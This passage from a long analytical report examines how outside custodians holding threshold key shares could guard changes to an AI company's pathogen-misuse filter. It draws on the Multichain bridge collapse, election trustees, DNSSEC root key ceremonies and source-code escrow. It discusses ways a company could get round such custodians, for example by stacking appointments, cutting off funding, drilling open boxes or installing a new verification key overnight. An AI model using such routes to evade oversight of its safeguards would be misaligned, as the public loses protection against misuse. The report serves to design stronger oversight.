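or 2%, more than 3,000 times the figure for independent custodians. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding custodians doesn't help if the same event reaches them too.

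A smaller overlap also raises the risk. Suppose three custodians use the same cloud provider, and there is a 2% chance of an event there that exposes their shares. After such an event the attacker needs only two of the other four, so the total risk of capture rises to about 0.03%, nearly fifty times the original figure. If the event destroys the three shares instead, that loss is enough to cause a blockage, and the risk of blockage rises from 0.38% to 2.4%. When only two custodians share a provider, the risk of capture rises to about 0.003% if the event exposes their shares, and the risk of blockage rises to about 0.8% if it destroys them. A sensible rule for the AI company would therefore be that no more than two of the seven custodians depend on the same outside party.

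| Common cause | How it could affect several custodians | What to ask each custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A manager can instruct or dismiss them | Who can dismiss you or tell you how to sign? |
| Cloud account | Its owner can lock them out or copy their shares | Who owns the account, and who can reset the password? |
| Device vendor | One faulty or malicious update can expose every share | Who made the device, and who updates it? |
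| Funder | A threat to withdraw money puts pressure on them all | Who provides a large part of your income? |
| Country | One government can give them all the same order | Which courts have power over you? |
| Lawyer | They all act on the same mistaken or biased advice | Who would advise you in a dispute, and who pays? |

Custodians who differ in all these respects may still rely on the same flawed protocol. Benaloh and colleagues give an example from elections. A common procedure for jointly generating a key is safe if most trustees are honest, but a later paper that voting-system designers relied on wrongly extended this guarantee to any threshold. If all three trustees in a group must cooperate to decrypt, a dishonest one can wait until the other two have published their public values, then pick a private key and publish numbers that make the group's public key match it. The honest trustees'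 checks succeed, but the dishonest trustee can now decrypt everything alone. Buying devices from different vendors would not have prevented this. Belenios, a voting system whose designers cited that paper, avoided the flaw because it also makes each trustee prove knowledge of their final share.

### Multichain

Multichain ran a bridge between blockchains. The bridge locked coins that customers deposited on one chain and issued tokens on another that worked like IOUs. A divided key controlled the locked coins. According to Delphi Digital's *What Is Multichain?*, various organisations, institutions and individuals ran the nodes, the servers that signed transactions together. LlamaRisk's *Cross-Chain Gauges & Ecosystem Assessment* counted 21 nodes. If an attacker had needed to capture a bare majority of 21 independent nodes, each with a 5% chance of capture, the chance of success would have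 been about one in a billion.

On 21 May 2023 Chinese police took the chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home. The company's closing statement, which Binance republished, describes what followed. The team learned from the node operators that they had lost access to their servers. All the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could access, and the police had his computers, phones and hardware wallets. Within three days customers were complaining that their transfers were stuck.

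On 4 June Zhaojun's family got into the cloud platform using information stored on his home computer. They let the company's engineers use that computer, but only to repair two parts of the system. On 7 July someone moved the locked coins to unknown addresses. The High Court of Singapore's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024) gives the amount as more than US$127 million. Zhaojun's sister reported that the platform's records showed a login from the city of Kunming, followed by the transfers. Two days later she moved other customers' coins to her own addresses to preserve them, according to the statement. The police detained her on 13 July, and the company closed. It couldn't take down its website because it had no access to the domain account.

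Blockworks' *Multichain* reported that the company blamed Zhaojun and his sister for the withdrawals, but its statement does not identify the person who logged in from Kunming. In the Singapore case, a Multichain customer claimed that the terms of use promised nodes "incapable of one-person control". Multichain did not take part, so the judge relied mainly on the customer's account and made no finding on its merits. The company was liable by default, and he awarded the customer about US$2.2 million. Liquidators were still pursuing US$63 million of the stolen money more than two years after the theft, according to The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025).

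The shared account caused both kinds of failure. In May, losing it locked the operators out of their own nodes, and in July the account apparently gave someone enough control to move the coins without breaking the cryptography.

A questionnaire might not have exposed the problem, since an operator with a working login could honestly have described the node as their own. A drill would have revealed more. The AI company's custodians could run one by suspending one shared account or supplier at a time and checking whether five of them can still sign.

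### How independent election trustees are

Elections offer the best-documented comparison, and Benaloh and colleagues find little real independence among election trustees. In Franklin County, Idaho, ordinary citizens served as trustees in the 2022 general election, using devices and software that others had set up for them. Each device required its trustee's fingerprint, but the election administrator kept the devices in safes, along with thumb drives containing copies of the keys. The trustees seem to have had minimal real influence. However, only 113 voters cast ballots, and the system did not link ballots to names.

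The Swiss postal service spreads its part of the key over four machines with four different operating systems. This protects against a flaw in any one operating system, but all the teams that run the machines appear to answer to the postal service. The cantons generate further keys, which may add more independence than the four machines do. At the Belgian university UCLouvain, trustees generated their keys on laptops without hard disks or network connections, while outside experts supervised. The trustees kept control of their keys but had to rely on the experts to judge whether the equipment was safe.

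The IACR's trustees were experts but were close to the organisation whose votes they protected. Minutes published by the IACR (2025) list Yung as a director and Abdalla as president in October 2025, so board members held keys in an election to their own board.

Benaloh and colleagues also point out that even an honest election organiser has a strong reason to keep copies of all the keys, because the public will blame the organiser if a volunteer loses a key and the election fails. An AI company would feel the same pressure, since three lost shares could stop it from updating its safeguards. If it kept backups of five shares, it could sign without the custodians. The custodians should therefore make their own backups and keep them where the company cannot reach them.

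Benaloh and colleagues would like trustees to be well trained, to bring devices and software from sources they trust, and to inspect what they are asked to decrypt. They doubt this will become common soon. As an alternative, they propose replacing the trustees with secure enclaves, which log every use of the key and can prove what code they are running. This may suit an election, where the record shows afterwards whether anyone decrypted more than the tally. It wouldn't suit the seven custodians, because an enclave processes whatever the administrator submits and cannot judge whether a looser pathogen filter is wise.

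### Appointment, payment and removal

Even custodians who are independent at the start will eventually retire, change jobs or lose interest, and someone has to choose their successors. If the AI company chooses them and one of the original custodians leaves each year, its own appointees will form a quorum after five years. If it can also dismiss custodians, it can get a quorum sooner. For example, if three of the seven refuse to loosen the filter and the other four are willing to sign, the company has to replace only one of the three.

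The rule that five current custodians must sign every new list of keys prevents part of this. But a company that cannot alter the list can still cancel a custodian's contract and leave the position unfilled, so the contract needs the same protection as the list.

Different outside bodies could appoint the custodians for fixed, non-renewable terms, with a university senate filling one seat and a medical charity another. Chaum's idea of letting the remaining trustees choose replacements also keeps the company out, but five like-minded custodians could keep choosing people like themselves. Having outside bodies nominate candidates and five custodians approve them seems better than either method alone, though it is slower. When Yung resigned, the IACR announced his successor together with the new vote. The IACR needed to act quickly because it had to restart the election, but a company in a dispute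 could use an equally fast process to replace an objector before anyone noticed.

Desmedt and Slinko found that nobody may bother to sign, which is a reason to pay custodians. A fee for each approval would be buying signatures. A flat fee for giving a reasoned answer by a deadline, whether the answer is yes or no, rewards the work without favouring either result. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues note that holders of key shares may be unpaid, paid, insured or liable to penalties, and that attackers can exploit these incentives through bribery or collusion. They want designers to state who pays the costs of recovery and who bears disputed losses. For the seven custodians, the source of the money matters as much as the amount. If the company pays all of them from its annual budget, it can put pressure on them by threatening to stop. It could instead pay several years' fees in advance into a trust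 from which it cannot withdraw the money.

Someone must also be able to remove a custodian who has died, disappeared or started selling signatures. Benaloh and colleagues consider a similar problem with their enclaves, where an administrator might falsely report that a device has failed so that the device never has to prove it destroyed its share. They have the other devices refresh their shares without it, which makes the excluded share useless. A refresh would do the same to a human custodian's share, but a false report could still remove someone who might have refused to sign.

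The grounds for removal should therefore be written down in advance, and removal should require the agreement of five of the other six custodians. The drawback is that two allies can protect a corrupt colleague, but the company cannot remove an honest one by itself. Any change awaiting signature should be put on hold until the new custodian has had time to study it.

The group should fill each vacancy as soon as it occurs, because it needs a quorum to admit a new custodian. The outside bodies could name reserves at the start, and each reserve should pass the same independence checks as the custodian they may replace.

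## The key ceremonies of the internet's root zone

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Since 2010, one group of custodians has helped guard a signing key that protects the DNS, in sessions that anyone can now watch online.

The original DNS had no defence against forged answers, so a criminal who tampered with a reply could send a bank's customers to a fake website. DNSSEC, a set of security extensions, adds digital signatures. Domains form a tree, and signatures at each level authenticate the keys of the level below. Signatures in the root zone, which lists top-level domains such as .org and .jp, authenticate the key of .org, and signatures in .org authenticate the key of example.org. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can check every link in this chain. The root has no level above it, so the resolver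 must already have the root's public key, known as the trust anchor. The matching private key is the root key-signing key (KSK). Someone who could use it freely could make forged records for any domain look genuine. If nobody could use it, the existing signatures would eventually expire, and resolvers that check them would stop finding addresses.

### Who holds what

Two American organisations share the work of signing. ICANN, a California non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, looks after the KSK through its affiliate PTI. ICANN does its root-zone work under the older name IANA. Verisign, the company that runs .com, has a separate zone-signing key. *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, a CircleID article by Duane Wessels of Verisign, explains that the KSK signs only the list of current keys, and Verisign's key signs everything else in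 the root zone. Verisign changes its key every three months, so ICANN must sign a new list every quarter.

Volunteers from the internet's technical community, called trusted community representatives, take part as outsiders. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires them to come from separate organisations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Some serve as Crypto Officers, who attend the regular ceremonies, and others as Recovery Key Share Holders, who would help if ICANN had to restore the key from a backup.

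| Who | What they hold | Where it is | How many must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN staff | The HSMs, the backups and access to the safes | Two secure facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia | Several, in different roles |
| Crypto Officers, seven for each facility | A metal key to a deposit box containing a credential for the HSM | The officer keeps the metal key, but the credential stays in the facility | Three of seven |
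| Recovery Key Share Holders, seven in all | A share of the secret that protects the backups | The holder keeps it | Five of seven |
| Verisign | The zone-signing key | Verisign's own systems | None of the representatives |

The HSM stores the whole KSK and enforces the three-of-seven rule, and the Crypto Officers do not hold parts of the key. They do not hold a secret code either, because IANA's published policy sets the PIN of every smart card to 11223344. The protection therefore comes from the boxes, the safes and the building.

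Recovery Key Share Holders have shares in the mathematical sense, but of the key that encrypts the KSK's backups, not of the KSK itself. Five shares are useless without a backup, and the backups never leave ICANN's care. Each holder has to prove once a year that they still have their share.

New hardware has changed what the recovery holders' shares unlock. The older HSMs, called Keypers, exported an encrypted copy of the KSK onto smart cards, two for each facility, and the holders had shares of the Storage Master Key that could decrypt it. The newer devices, made by Thales, copy the KSK into backup HSMs, again two for each facility, and the holders have shares of a secret called the Domain Key. Tamper-resistant hardware therefore now protects each backup, in addition to encryption. However, the policy used to require the highest level of a US security standard and now also allows the second-highest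 level of its successor. ICANN had little choice, because devices certified under the old standard were becoming scarce.

Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, recount that the change also led ICANN to abandon a new KSK it had generated in 2023. The manufacturer had ended support for the Keypers, and the key would have stayed in use longer than the devices. ICANN generated the present key on the Thales devices in April 2024.

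### An afternoon in El Segundo

On 12 August 2026 ICANN held its 62nd ceremony. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists two aims: to sign Verisign's keys for the last quarter of the year and to destroy two old HSMs. ICANN published a proposed script, and afterwards a copy with notes made that day. These scripts prescribe almost every movement. According to slides by Filip, a Crypto Officer, a ceremony in April 2023 had a 44-page script and took 19 people three and a half hours.

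In Filip's numbering of the barriers around the key, the ceremony room is tier 4, the safe room inside it tier 5, the safes tier 6 and the deposit boxes tier 7. ICANN's staff work in the inner zone while the representatives watch. *Signing the root in public* (2025), which a representative wrote for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes how the representatives compare serial numbers and inspect the seals on tamper-evident bags. One safe contains the equipment, and another contains the officers' deposit boxes. Each officer's metal key opens one box, which contains a credential.

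The staff then start a laptop from a read-only medium, which used to be a DVD and is now an SD card. Anyone can download the operating system from IANA's website, along with a hash to check it against. The staff connect the HSM to the laptop, never to a network, and insert three credentials one after another. At least three officers must stay while the device is active. In August the HSM's log began at 2:12 p.m., more than an hour into the ceremony.

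Before signing, everyone has to be sure that the laptop has the right file. Verisign prepares this file, a signing request, a month or two in advance. It divides the quarter into nine periods of about ten days and lists the keys for each. The laptop computes a hash of the request and displays it as 32 words, so people can compare it by ear. In Wessels's example, the list begins "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". A Verisign employee proves their identity and employment, then reads out the words from Verisign's own copy while the others follow on the screen. If someone had changed even one character of the request on its way from Verisign, the words would differ.

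One signing was enough with the older HSM generation and no key change under way. In August there were four, logged between 3:01 and 3:17 p.m., because a new KSK was due to take over in October. ICANN wanted signatures ready for making the switch, reversing it or postponing it. The fourth set apparently covered a case in which ICANN had already withdrawn the new key. A member of the security team takes the signatures away on a USB stick, and ICANN usually sends them to Verisign the next day.

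While shutting down the HSM, the staff may test the credentials that the ceremony did not need. Testing reveals a failed card while there are still enough working ones. ICANN's *Revised DPS for the Root Zone KSK*, a notice of changes to its practice statement, credits the representatives with this idea. The equipment then goes back into sealed, numbered bags and into the safes, and the visitors stay for a debriefing. IANA's website has the footage from three cameras, the laptop and HSM logs, and a record of each signing.

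It also has a certificate for the destruction of the critical components of HSMs 5W and 6W. The Culpeper facility had dealt with its own pair, 5E and 6E, after the previous ceremony in April, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026). Retired HSMs pose the same danger as old shares because a forgotten one might still contain a usable key. Witnesses can account for copies more easily here than when someone wipes a share from a laptop, because the policy lets the KSK leave an HSM only as an encrypted copy for distribution or backup, and each copy goes into a numbered bag.

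### Could ICANN sign without the representatives?

ICANN can sign without the officers' help. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) sets out the steps for when the officers cannot attend and a signature is about to expire. The staff first tell the officers that a ceremony is necessary and look for another date. If time allows, the officers can send their metal keys by courier in tamper-evident packaging. Otherwise the staff film the event, drill the boxes open and sign. Once enough officers can attend, they receive new box keys at a special ceremony.

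The procedure is meant for absence, and it is less clear whether it would also cover a refusal. It defines a signing disaster as an inability to hold a normal ceremony at either site because of unforeseen events outside the operator's control. A strike by the officers could plausibly meet that definition. Five of the seven officers at one facility would have to stay away to leave fewer than three, and ICANN could then use the other facility, so ten of the fourteen would have to refuse before drilling became an option. The officers receive notice of the drilling, but the procedure gives them no vote on it. A policy committee advises the staff and the executives.

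This override exists because the signatures expire, and without it the ten volunteer officers could let them lapse by staying away. The policy limits each signature to 21 days, and ICANN makes a quarter's worth at a time. If every officer had stayed away from the ceremony planned for 12 November 2026, the signatures made in August would have lasted until about 10 January, judging by the schedule for the same quarter of 2022. ICANN would have had about eight weeks to persuade the officers to attend or to hire a locksmith. After that, resolvers that check signatures would have rejected the root's key list, affecting users around the world who had no part in the dispute.

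In 2020 the lock on a safe failed, and the APNIC author recalls that this delayed the ceremony by two days. The officers were present and willing to take part, and a single dissenting officer could not have caused such a delay. The failure gave ICANN a stronger reason to leave spare time between the ceremony and the expiry of the signatures.

The pandemic was a harder test. Wessels and Arends write that remote attendance replaced the usual ceremonies in 2021 and that normal ones resumed only in 2022. An officer attending by video can still object to what they see, but cannot take their metal key home. In April 2020 ICANN added a rule that lets it make signatures further ahead than usual if it may be unable to hold later ceremonies. ICANN and Verisign must both consent, and their executives must approve. ICANN keeps the extra signatures in secure storage and hands them over as they fall due,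 so officers cannot block their release by withholding keys.

Replacing a representative is routine. The operator's security team keeps the list of officers and organises the handover of box keys. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, a calendar of past and planned sessions, shows that five of the fourteen officers and two of the seven recovery holders changed between November 2023 and November 2025. Three of the new officers serve at Culpeper, enough to activate an HSM there. Nothing suggests ICANN chose them for their obedience, and the rule against ties to ICANN still applied. The AI company's custodians would be better protected, because five of them must sign any new list of keys.

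### Witnesses with keys

The representatives have limited control over the KSK. They never touch it, their PIN is public, and their boxes can be drilled open without their metal keys. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* lists the officers' tasks as bringing a box key, watching, commenting and telling the wider community whether the ceremony went properly. They also have little to decide. The spoken words confirm that the request came from Verisign, but an officer cannot judge whether the keys in it are good ones. A custodian of the pathogen filter, by contrast, would have to read the proposed rules and judge them.

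The representatives cannot prevent ICANN from using the key openly, but their metal keys make it hard to use secretly between ceremonies. To sign a forged key list in secret, ICANN employees would have to get into the safes, break open three boxes and avoid or alter the camera recordings. At the next ceremony, officers would arrive with their keys and find the locks broken. This design fits IANA's policy, which describes undetected use of the key as "completely unacceptable".

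The value of that depends on whether they pay attention, and there is some evidence that they do. One change the APNIC author mentions is a plastic shield that keeps people from seeing the contacts of an SD card. In a report published by LACNIC (2025), the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, another officer wrote that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in his two years without an exception, meaning a departure from the written steps. A group that records an exception at almost every session is probably not just signing off on whatever happens.

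ICANN (2024) announced that the accounting firm RSM had completed the fourteenth consecutive audit of the root key's management without an exception, for the year to November 2023. An exception is a control that did not work as described, so a year's audit can be clean even if a ceremony departed from its script. The audit tests whether ICANN follows its procedures. Since those procedures include drilling, a properly filmed drilling would not count as a failure.

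### American facilities and foreign officers

The representatives come from many countries, but the key stays in the United States, where both facilities, ICANN, PTI and Verisign are located. The APNIC author worries that government action could prevent representatives, including those from abroad, from reaching the facilities, and suggests adding a site near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. A foreign site would help if the officers could not enter the country or if the authorities closed both buildings. It would help less against a compulsion order, because ICANN would still be a Californian corporation whose managers had to obey American courts.

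The officers' nationalities add little protection against such an order. A court in California may have no power over an officer in Prague, but the credential that the officer's key unlocks is in California or Virginia, and ICANN's staff know how to open the box that holds it. Recovery holders abroad do have shares that are out of reach, but by withholding them they could only prevent a restoration from backup, which ICANN does not need while its HSMs work.

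ICANN has dealt with both courts and sanctions, though in disputes about the root zone's contents rather than its keys. Victims of terrorism who had won American judgments against Iran tried to seize the country's domain, .ir. ICANN opposed them, and in 2016 a federal appeals court refused the seizure because of the harm to third parties. On 28 February 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains. Two days later Göran Marby, then the chief executive, refused on the grounds that ICANN had to remain neutral and had no authority to impose sanctions. His reply covered requests from governments and did not promise that ICANN would disobey a court, which it could hardly promise.

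The officers would have no part in such a case. Removing .ir would change the contents of the root zone, which Verisign signs with its own key, and the KSK would still be used to sign that key as before. Control of the KSK therefore gives the representatives no say over most of what is signed beneath it. The AI company's custodians would face the same limitation if they approved only a list of authorised signing keys and the company signed the safeguard files itself.

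An order could instead target the KSK itself, for instance by requiring ICANN to sign a false key list for a spy agency. IANA's disaster procedure covers neither such an order nor sanctions, although an order that closed both facilities would presumably make them "unavailable". In a normal ceremony, the officers would see an unusual signing request and could object. If ICANN drilled open the boxes instead, the officers would find out later, unless the court had also imposed secrecy and ICANN repaired the boxes convincingly.

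### The key change of 11 October 2026

Each resolver has its own copy of the trust anchor, so even complete control over the private key would not give ICANN control over the resolvers. A new KSK is useless until resolvers accept it, and IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes three ways they can do so. Software makers can include the new key in an update, an administrator can install it by hand, or the resolver can follow the automatic procedure in RFC 5011. Under RFC 5011, a resolver that finds a new key in the root zone, signed with the current key, waits 30 days before trusting it.

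The first change of key shows how much ICANN depends on this acceptance. ICANN had planned the switch for October 2017, but a small group of resolvers sent confusing reports. Some seemed to lack the new key, and others reported keys that the root had never used. ICANN delayed the switch by a year while it studied the reports and contacted software developers and operators who had not updated. After the switch on 11 October 2018, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption and no significant number of users with lasting problems.

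For the second change, ICANN published the new key, KSK-2024, in January 2025, 21 months before it was to take over. After about 500 days, more than 95% of the resolvers that send reports had adopted it, nearly the same adoption curve as in the first change. Adoption among resolvers that send no reports is uncertain. Wessels and Arends also found that about 3.5% of the reporting resolvers still kept the first key, which ICANN had revoked in 2019.

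On 11 October 2026 KSK-2024 began signing in place of the old key. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement four days later that the switch had gone as planned. ICANN had also received reports of affected systems, which it was still assessing. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from a German newsletter, gives two examples. An administrator reported that mail servers on Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer find signed domains, so emails got stuck, and the owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key. The newsletter reported no known major failures, but it was written only about two days after the switch, when some resolvers could still have been using stored copies of the old key list.

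The old key is still a valid trust anchor. ICANN plans to mark it as revoked on 11 January 2027, remove it from the root zone on 22 March and begin deleting it from the HSMs at a ceremony in late April. Until then, the private key, which served for eight years, remains valuable to an attacker.

### A new algorithm by 2030

Both changes so far replaced one RSA key with another. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* would move the root to ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature algorithm that many top-level domains already use and that produces much shorter signatures. ICANN intends to generate the new key in the second quarter of 2027. It would then publish ECDSA signatures for a quarter before publishing the corresponding keys, sign everything with both algorithms for almost two years, and finish destroying the RSA key in 2030.

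Signing twice makes the root's replies longer. Replies above 1,232 bytes often have to travel by a slower method, so ICANN wants to shorten Verisign's RSA key from 2,048 to 1,536 bits for about three years. Several commenters objected, and ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) records their estimate that security would fall from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96. Each bit doubles the work of an attack, so this would make the key between about 65,000 and four million times easier to break. ICANN answered that each key is exposed for only about 110 days, which is too short for any attack that is feasible today. Its security advisers agreed that the shorter key was advisable but wanted an independent estimate of what an attack would cost.

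Critics also objected to the spare signatures that ICANN makes so that it can reverse or postpone each step. They feared that someone could use an old set after the root had moved past that step. ICANN replied that it already worked this way and said it would consider the concern. The danger is real but short-lived, because each signature is valid only between its start and end dates.

ICANN received twelve submissions and kept the plan's structure. It acknowledged that it had not defined what would make it extend a phase, and promised to publish criteria. It made these decisions in May 2026, before the federal warning that December about newly discovered weaknesses in current cryptography. If the unofficial accounts are right that RSA and elliptic curves are both affected, ICANN will have to re-examine both the shorter key and its replacement. Regardless, a large quantum computer could also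 break ECDSA, so the root may complete its four-year move to that algorithm by 2030 and then have to change algorithms again.

That slowness is partly deliberate and partly unavoidable. *DNSSEC Key Restore* (Obser and Pels, 2025) proposes a way for ordinary domains to recover from losing a signing key while their old signatures are still valid. It excludes the root because distributing a new trust anchor takes much longer than the signatures last. ICANN's disaster procedure does allow staff to generate a temporary KSK elsewhere if both facilities are closed. They could do that in an afternoon, but without the old key to sign the new one, automatic updates under RFC 5011 would not work, and resolvers would have to be updated by people who had checked that the new key was genuine.

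### What other custodians could copy

The public script and the spoken hash would suit the AI company's custodians. After reading a proposed change, each custodian could compute a hash of the file on their own computer, then compare it at the signing with the hash of the file in front of them. This would stop the company from showing them one filter and having them sign another. The script and the recording could be public even if parts of the filter had to stay secret. Outside auditors could check the seals, the logs and the destruction of old devices, provided that someone other than the company chose the auditors and set the standard.

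Most ceremonies take place on dates announced long in advance, although ICANN's policy requires it to be able to hold one at 30 days' notice. The company could also adopt a fixed schedule, accepting proposals to loosen a safeguard only once a quarter. This would give the custodians time to take advice and make a sudden request look suspicious. Urgent changes that tighten a safeguard need a faster process.

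The company should be more cautious about copying the root zone's use of signatures that expire. Expiring signatures prevent the reuse of old approvals, but if the model stopped whenever one ran out, three custodians could shut it down by doing nothing, and the company would have a good argument for keeping a way to override them. A version number also prevents reuse, and it keeps the current safeguards in force during a dispute, so the company would not face an emergency that only an override could solve.

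The root's best protection comes from resolver operators who do not work for ICANN and have 30 days to notice a suspicious key and reject it before it takes effect. This protection is also the hardest to reproduce, because the AI company owns the servers that check its custodians' signatures and could install a new public key on all of them overnight. To give its custodians similar backing, the company would have to let outsiders, such as data-centre operators or large customers, control some of these servers and refuse any new key that the existing custodians had not signed.

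## Source-code escrow and other releases on stated conditions

Software suppliers usually give customers a finished program or online access to it, but not the source code, the version that programmers write and can change. If the supplier fails, a hospital that runs its appointments on the program cannot repair it. In source-code escrow, a long-standing arrangement, customers pay a neutral party, the escrow agent, to keep a copy of the code and release it to them if an event named in the contract occurs. These contracts already settle many questions that the AI company's custodians would face, such as who decides in a dispute and who pays if the holder gets sued.

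### The three-party agreement

Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* (2020) is a British agent's model contract between the supplier, the customer and the agent. Within 20 business days of signing, the supplier must upload everything needed to build the product, including passwords, build instructions and the names of the people who understand it. Each new release requires a new deposit. The agent tests whether the files open and are free of viruses, and carries out a fuller verification only if the supplier or the customer orders one. Whoever orders the verification pays for it, unless the deposit is found to be incomplete, in which case the supplier pays and has 30 days to make a new deposit.

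The release conditions include the supplier's insolvency or closure, a failure to support the product that the supplier does not correct within ten business days of a written complaint, and a sale of the rights to someone who does not offer the customer similar protection within 60 days. The escrow firm Escode reported in *Please Release my Escrow* (2021) that almost all the agreements sent for legal review changed the standard release conditions. According to a guide by Heather Meeker, reprinted in Contreras's *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues* (2022), hardly any supplier objects to release after a liquidation. Many resist release after poor maintenance, because the duty may be vague, or after a takeover, because the condition could put off a buyer.

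The customer also needs permission to use the code, which still belongs to the supplier. Escrow London's template grants a free, worldwide licence on release, but only to continue the service the customer had contracted for. Meeker advises customers to have the licence granted at signing and usable only after a release. If the supplier only promises to grant one later, the customer may need a court to force the supplier to grant it, which courts are reluctant to do.

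### A contested release

Suppose the hospital's supplier stops fixing faults but denies it. The template's periods would give the following timetable, in business days from the hospital's first complaint.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The hospital complains to the supplier in writing. |
| 10 | The supplier's time to correct the failure runs out. |
| 11 | The hospital sends the agent a notarised declaration, and the agent emails a copy to the supplier. |
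| 21 | On the last permitted day, the supplier sends a certificate denying the failure. The agent forwards it to the hospital and keeps the code. |
| 22 | The hospital calls for arbitration, which it could have done as late as day 51. |
| 32 | Both sides' written arguments are due. |
| 52 | The arbitrator rules for the hospital, and the agent releases the code. |

The template sets no deadline for the ruling, so the last 20 days are a guess. The whole process takes more than ten weeks. If the supplier had stayed silent, the hospital would have had the code by day 31 at the latest. The supplier therefore gains about four weeks by signing one statement, for which it needs no evidence. It can also win by repairing the program on day 20, because the arbitrator decides only whether the failure still existed when the supplier objected. The next time the program breaks, the hospital must start again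 from day 0.

Arbitration may still be the faster route. Contreras notes that under many agreements a supplier's objection blocks a release until a court orders it, and asks whether this defeats the purpose of escrow. It largely does for a hospital whose program has stopped working, but less so for one whose supplier is slowly declining.

### Why deposits fail

A customer that wins the dispute may receive code it cannot use. According to Meeker, suppliers often leave deposits out of date, document the code poorly and omit other software it needs to run. The customer may also have no staff who can work on the code. Escode's *Why software escrow needs more than just storage* also lists encrypted files without passwords and deposits without build instructions. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* describes similar problems, but it takes its list from Meeker,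 so it is not independent confirmation.

How often deposits fail is unclear, because there seem to be no independent figures. The escrow agents Escode and EscrowTech sell tests for these faults, so they have a commercial reason to make failure sound common. The tests differ in price and in how much they show. The cheapest option in EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* is a $295 list of the files with their sizes, types and hashes, which shows that the files exist but not that they work. At the next level, an engineer reads the documentation and looks for missing components. Codekeeper's *AI escrow*, a sales page from another agent, offers storage and monthly checks from $599 a month, or $1,019 with up to four test rebuilds a year. Of these tests, only the rebuilds show whether someone can reconstruct the system, and they add about $5,000 a year.

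Some material never reaches the agent because the supplier has no right to deposit it. Meeker calls this the flow-down problem. If the hospital's program contains another firm's code, the supplier probably cannot pass on rights to it. She also wrote in 2018 that escrow had become much rarer, partly because an online service is nearly impossible to capture in a deposit. Agents have since adapted their products. Under Escrow London's template, for example, the supplier copies the customer's database to the agent's server on a schedule.

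### When the supplier goes bankrupt

Escrow is meant to help when a supplier collapses, but under American bankruptcy law the customer could once lose its licence at that point. A bankruptcy trustee, who manages the failed company's property for its creditors, can reject contracts that both sides still have to perform. In 1985 a federal appeals court let Richmond Metal Finishers reject a licence for a coating process that it had granted to a company called Lubrizol. Richmond wanted to sell or license the process on better terms, and Lubrizol lost rights it had already paid for. A software customer in the same position could have held the source code without the right to use it.

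Congress responded with *Public Law 100-506* (1988), which added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. If the trustee rejects a licence, the customer can treat it as ended or keep its rights as they stood just before the bankruptcy. A customer that keeps its rights must continue to pay royalties and may not deduct money that the supplier owes it. In return, the trustee must hand over any material the contract promises and must not interfere with the customer's right to obtain it "from another entity", such as an escrow agent. The ban on interference also applies before the trustee decides whether to reject the licence.

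The law also covers agreements "supplementary" to the licence. *Drafting Exercises*, a collection of sample clauses, therefore has the supplier acknowledge that the escrow agreement is supplementary. Under American law, a clause generally cannot end or change such a contract solely because one party is bankrupt. A party might therefore challenge a release condition that mentions only bankruptcy, so a failure to maintain the product seems a safer trigger.

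Section 365(n) preserves the customer's rights, but the law firm Finnegan points out that after rejection the supplier no longer owes maintenance, training or new releases. Keeping the rights can also be expensive. In a 1994 case about a machine that sold French fries, an appeals court treated a fixed licence fee as a royalty, so the licensee, which had kept its rights, had to pay $350,000 in overdue instalments and another $400,000 over time.

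The AI company's custodians would not have even the protection of section 365(n), because they do not license anything from the company. If the company went bankrupt, a trustee could probably reject the custody contract, since a buyer might pay more for the models if no outsider could veto changes to them. The custodians could claim damages, but they would have lost little except their fees. They would still have their keys, but the trustee would control the servers and could replace the verifier. Promising joint custody in customers' licences would not help much either, because section 365(n) does not let licensees force a bankrupt supplier to keep performing its other duties.

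### Could a custodian accept an escrow agent's terms?

Escrow agents take on as little responsibility as they can. Escrow London's template gives it no duty to check the facts in a certificate and lets it rely on any document it reasonably believes to be genuine. These terms would not suit the pathogen filter's custodians, who have to judge the change itself. A custodian who checked only that the paperwork was in order would add almost nothing to what the verifier already does. The contract should require custodians to give an honest, reasoned answer, but not to guarantee that it will turn out to be right.

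The template also limits the agent's financial risk. The supplier and the customer must indemnify the agent, covering its losses and legal costs if their dispute brings it into court. The agent's own liability cannot exceed one year's fees. At $599 a month, that would be $7,188, however much business the customer had lost.

Custodians would need this kind of protection because a custodian who approves a harmful change is more likely to be sued than one who refuses a useful one. Without it, a cautious custodian would refuse every change. But the template's cap does not apply to death or injury caused by negligence, which is the kind of harm a badly loosened pathogen filter could cause. An indemnity would therefore matter more than a cap. It should come from an insurer or, like the custodians' fees, from a fund the company pays into in advance. It should not cover a custodian who took a bribe.

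An agent that faces a lawsuit can also use interpleader, in which the holder of property asks a court to decide between rival claimants. The template lets the agent deposit the material with the court's clerk and leave the argument to the supplier and the customer. This works for source code because the agent only has to deliver it to the right person. A custodian has to exercise judgment, which it cannot leave with a clerk. If a custodian deposited its key or share, the court would become the custodian, and if five did so, the court could sign by itself. The custody agreement should therefore rule out interpleader, although a court order may override it.

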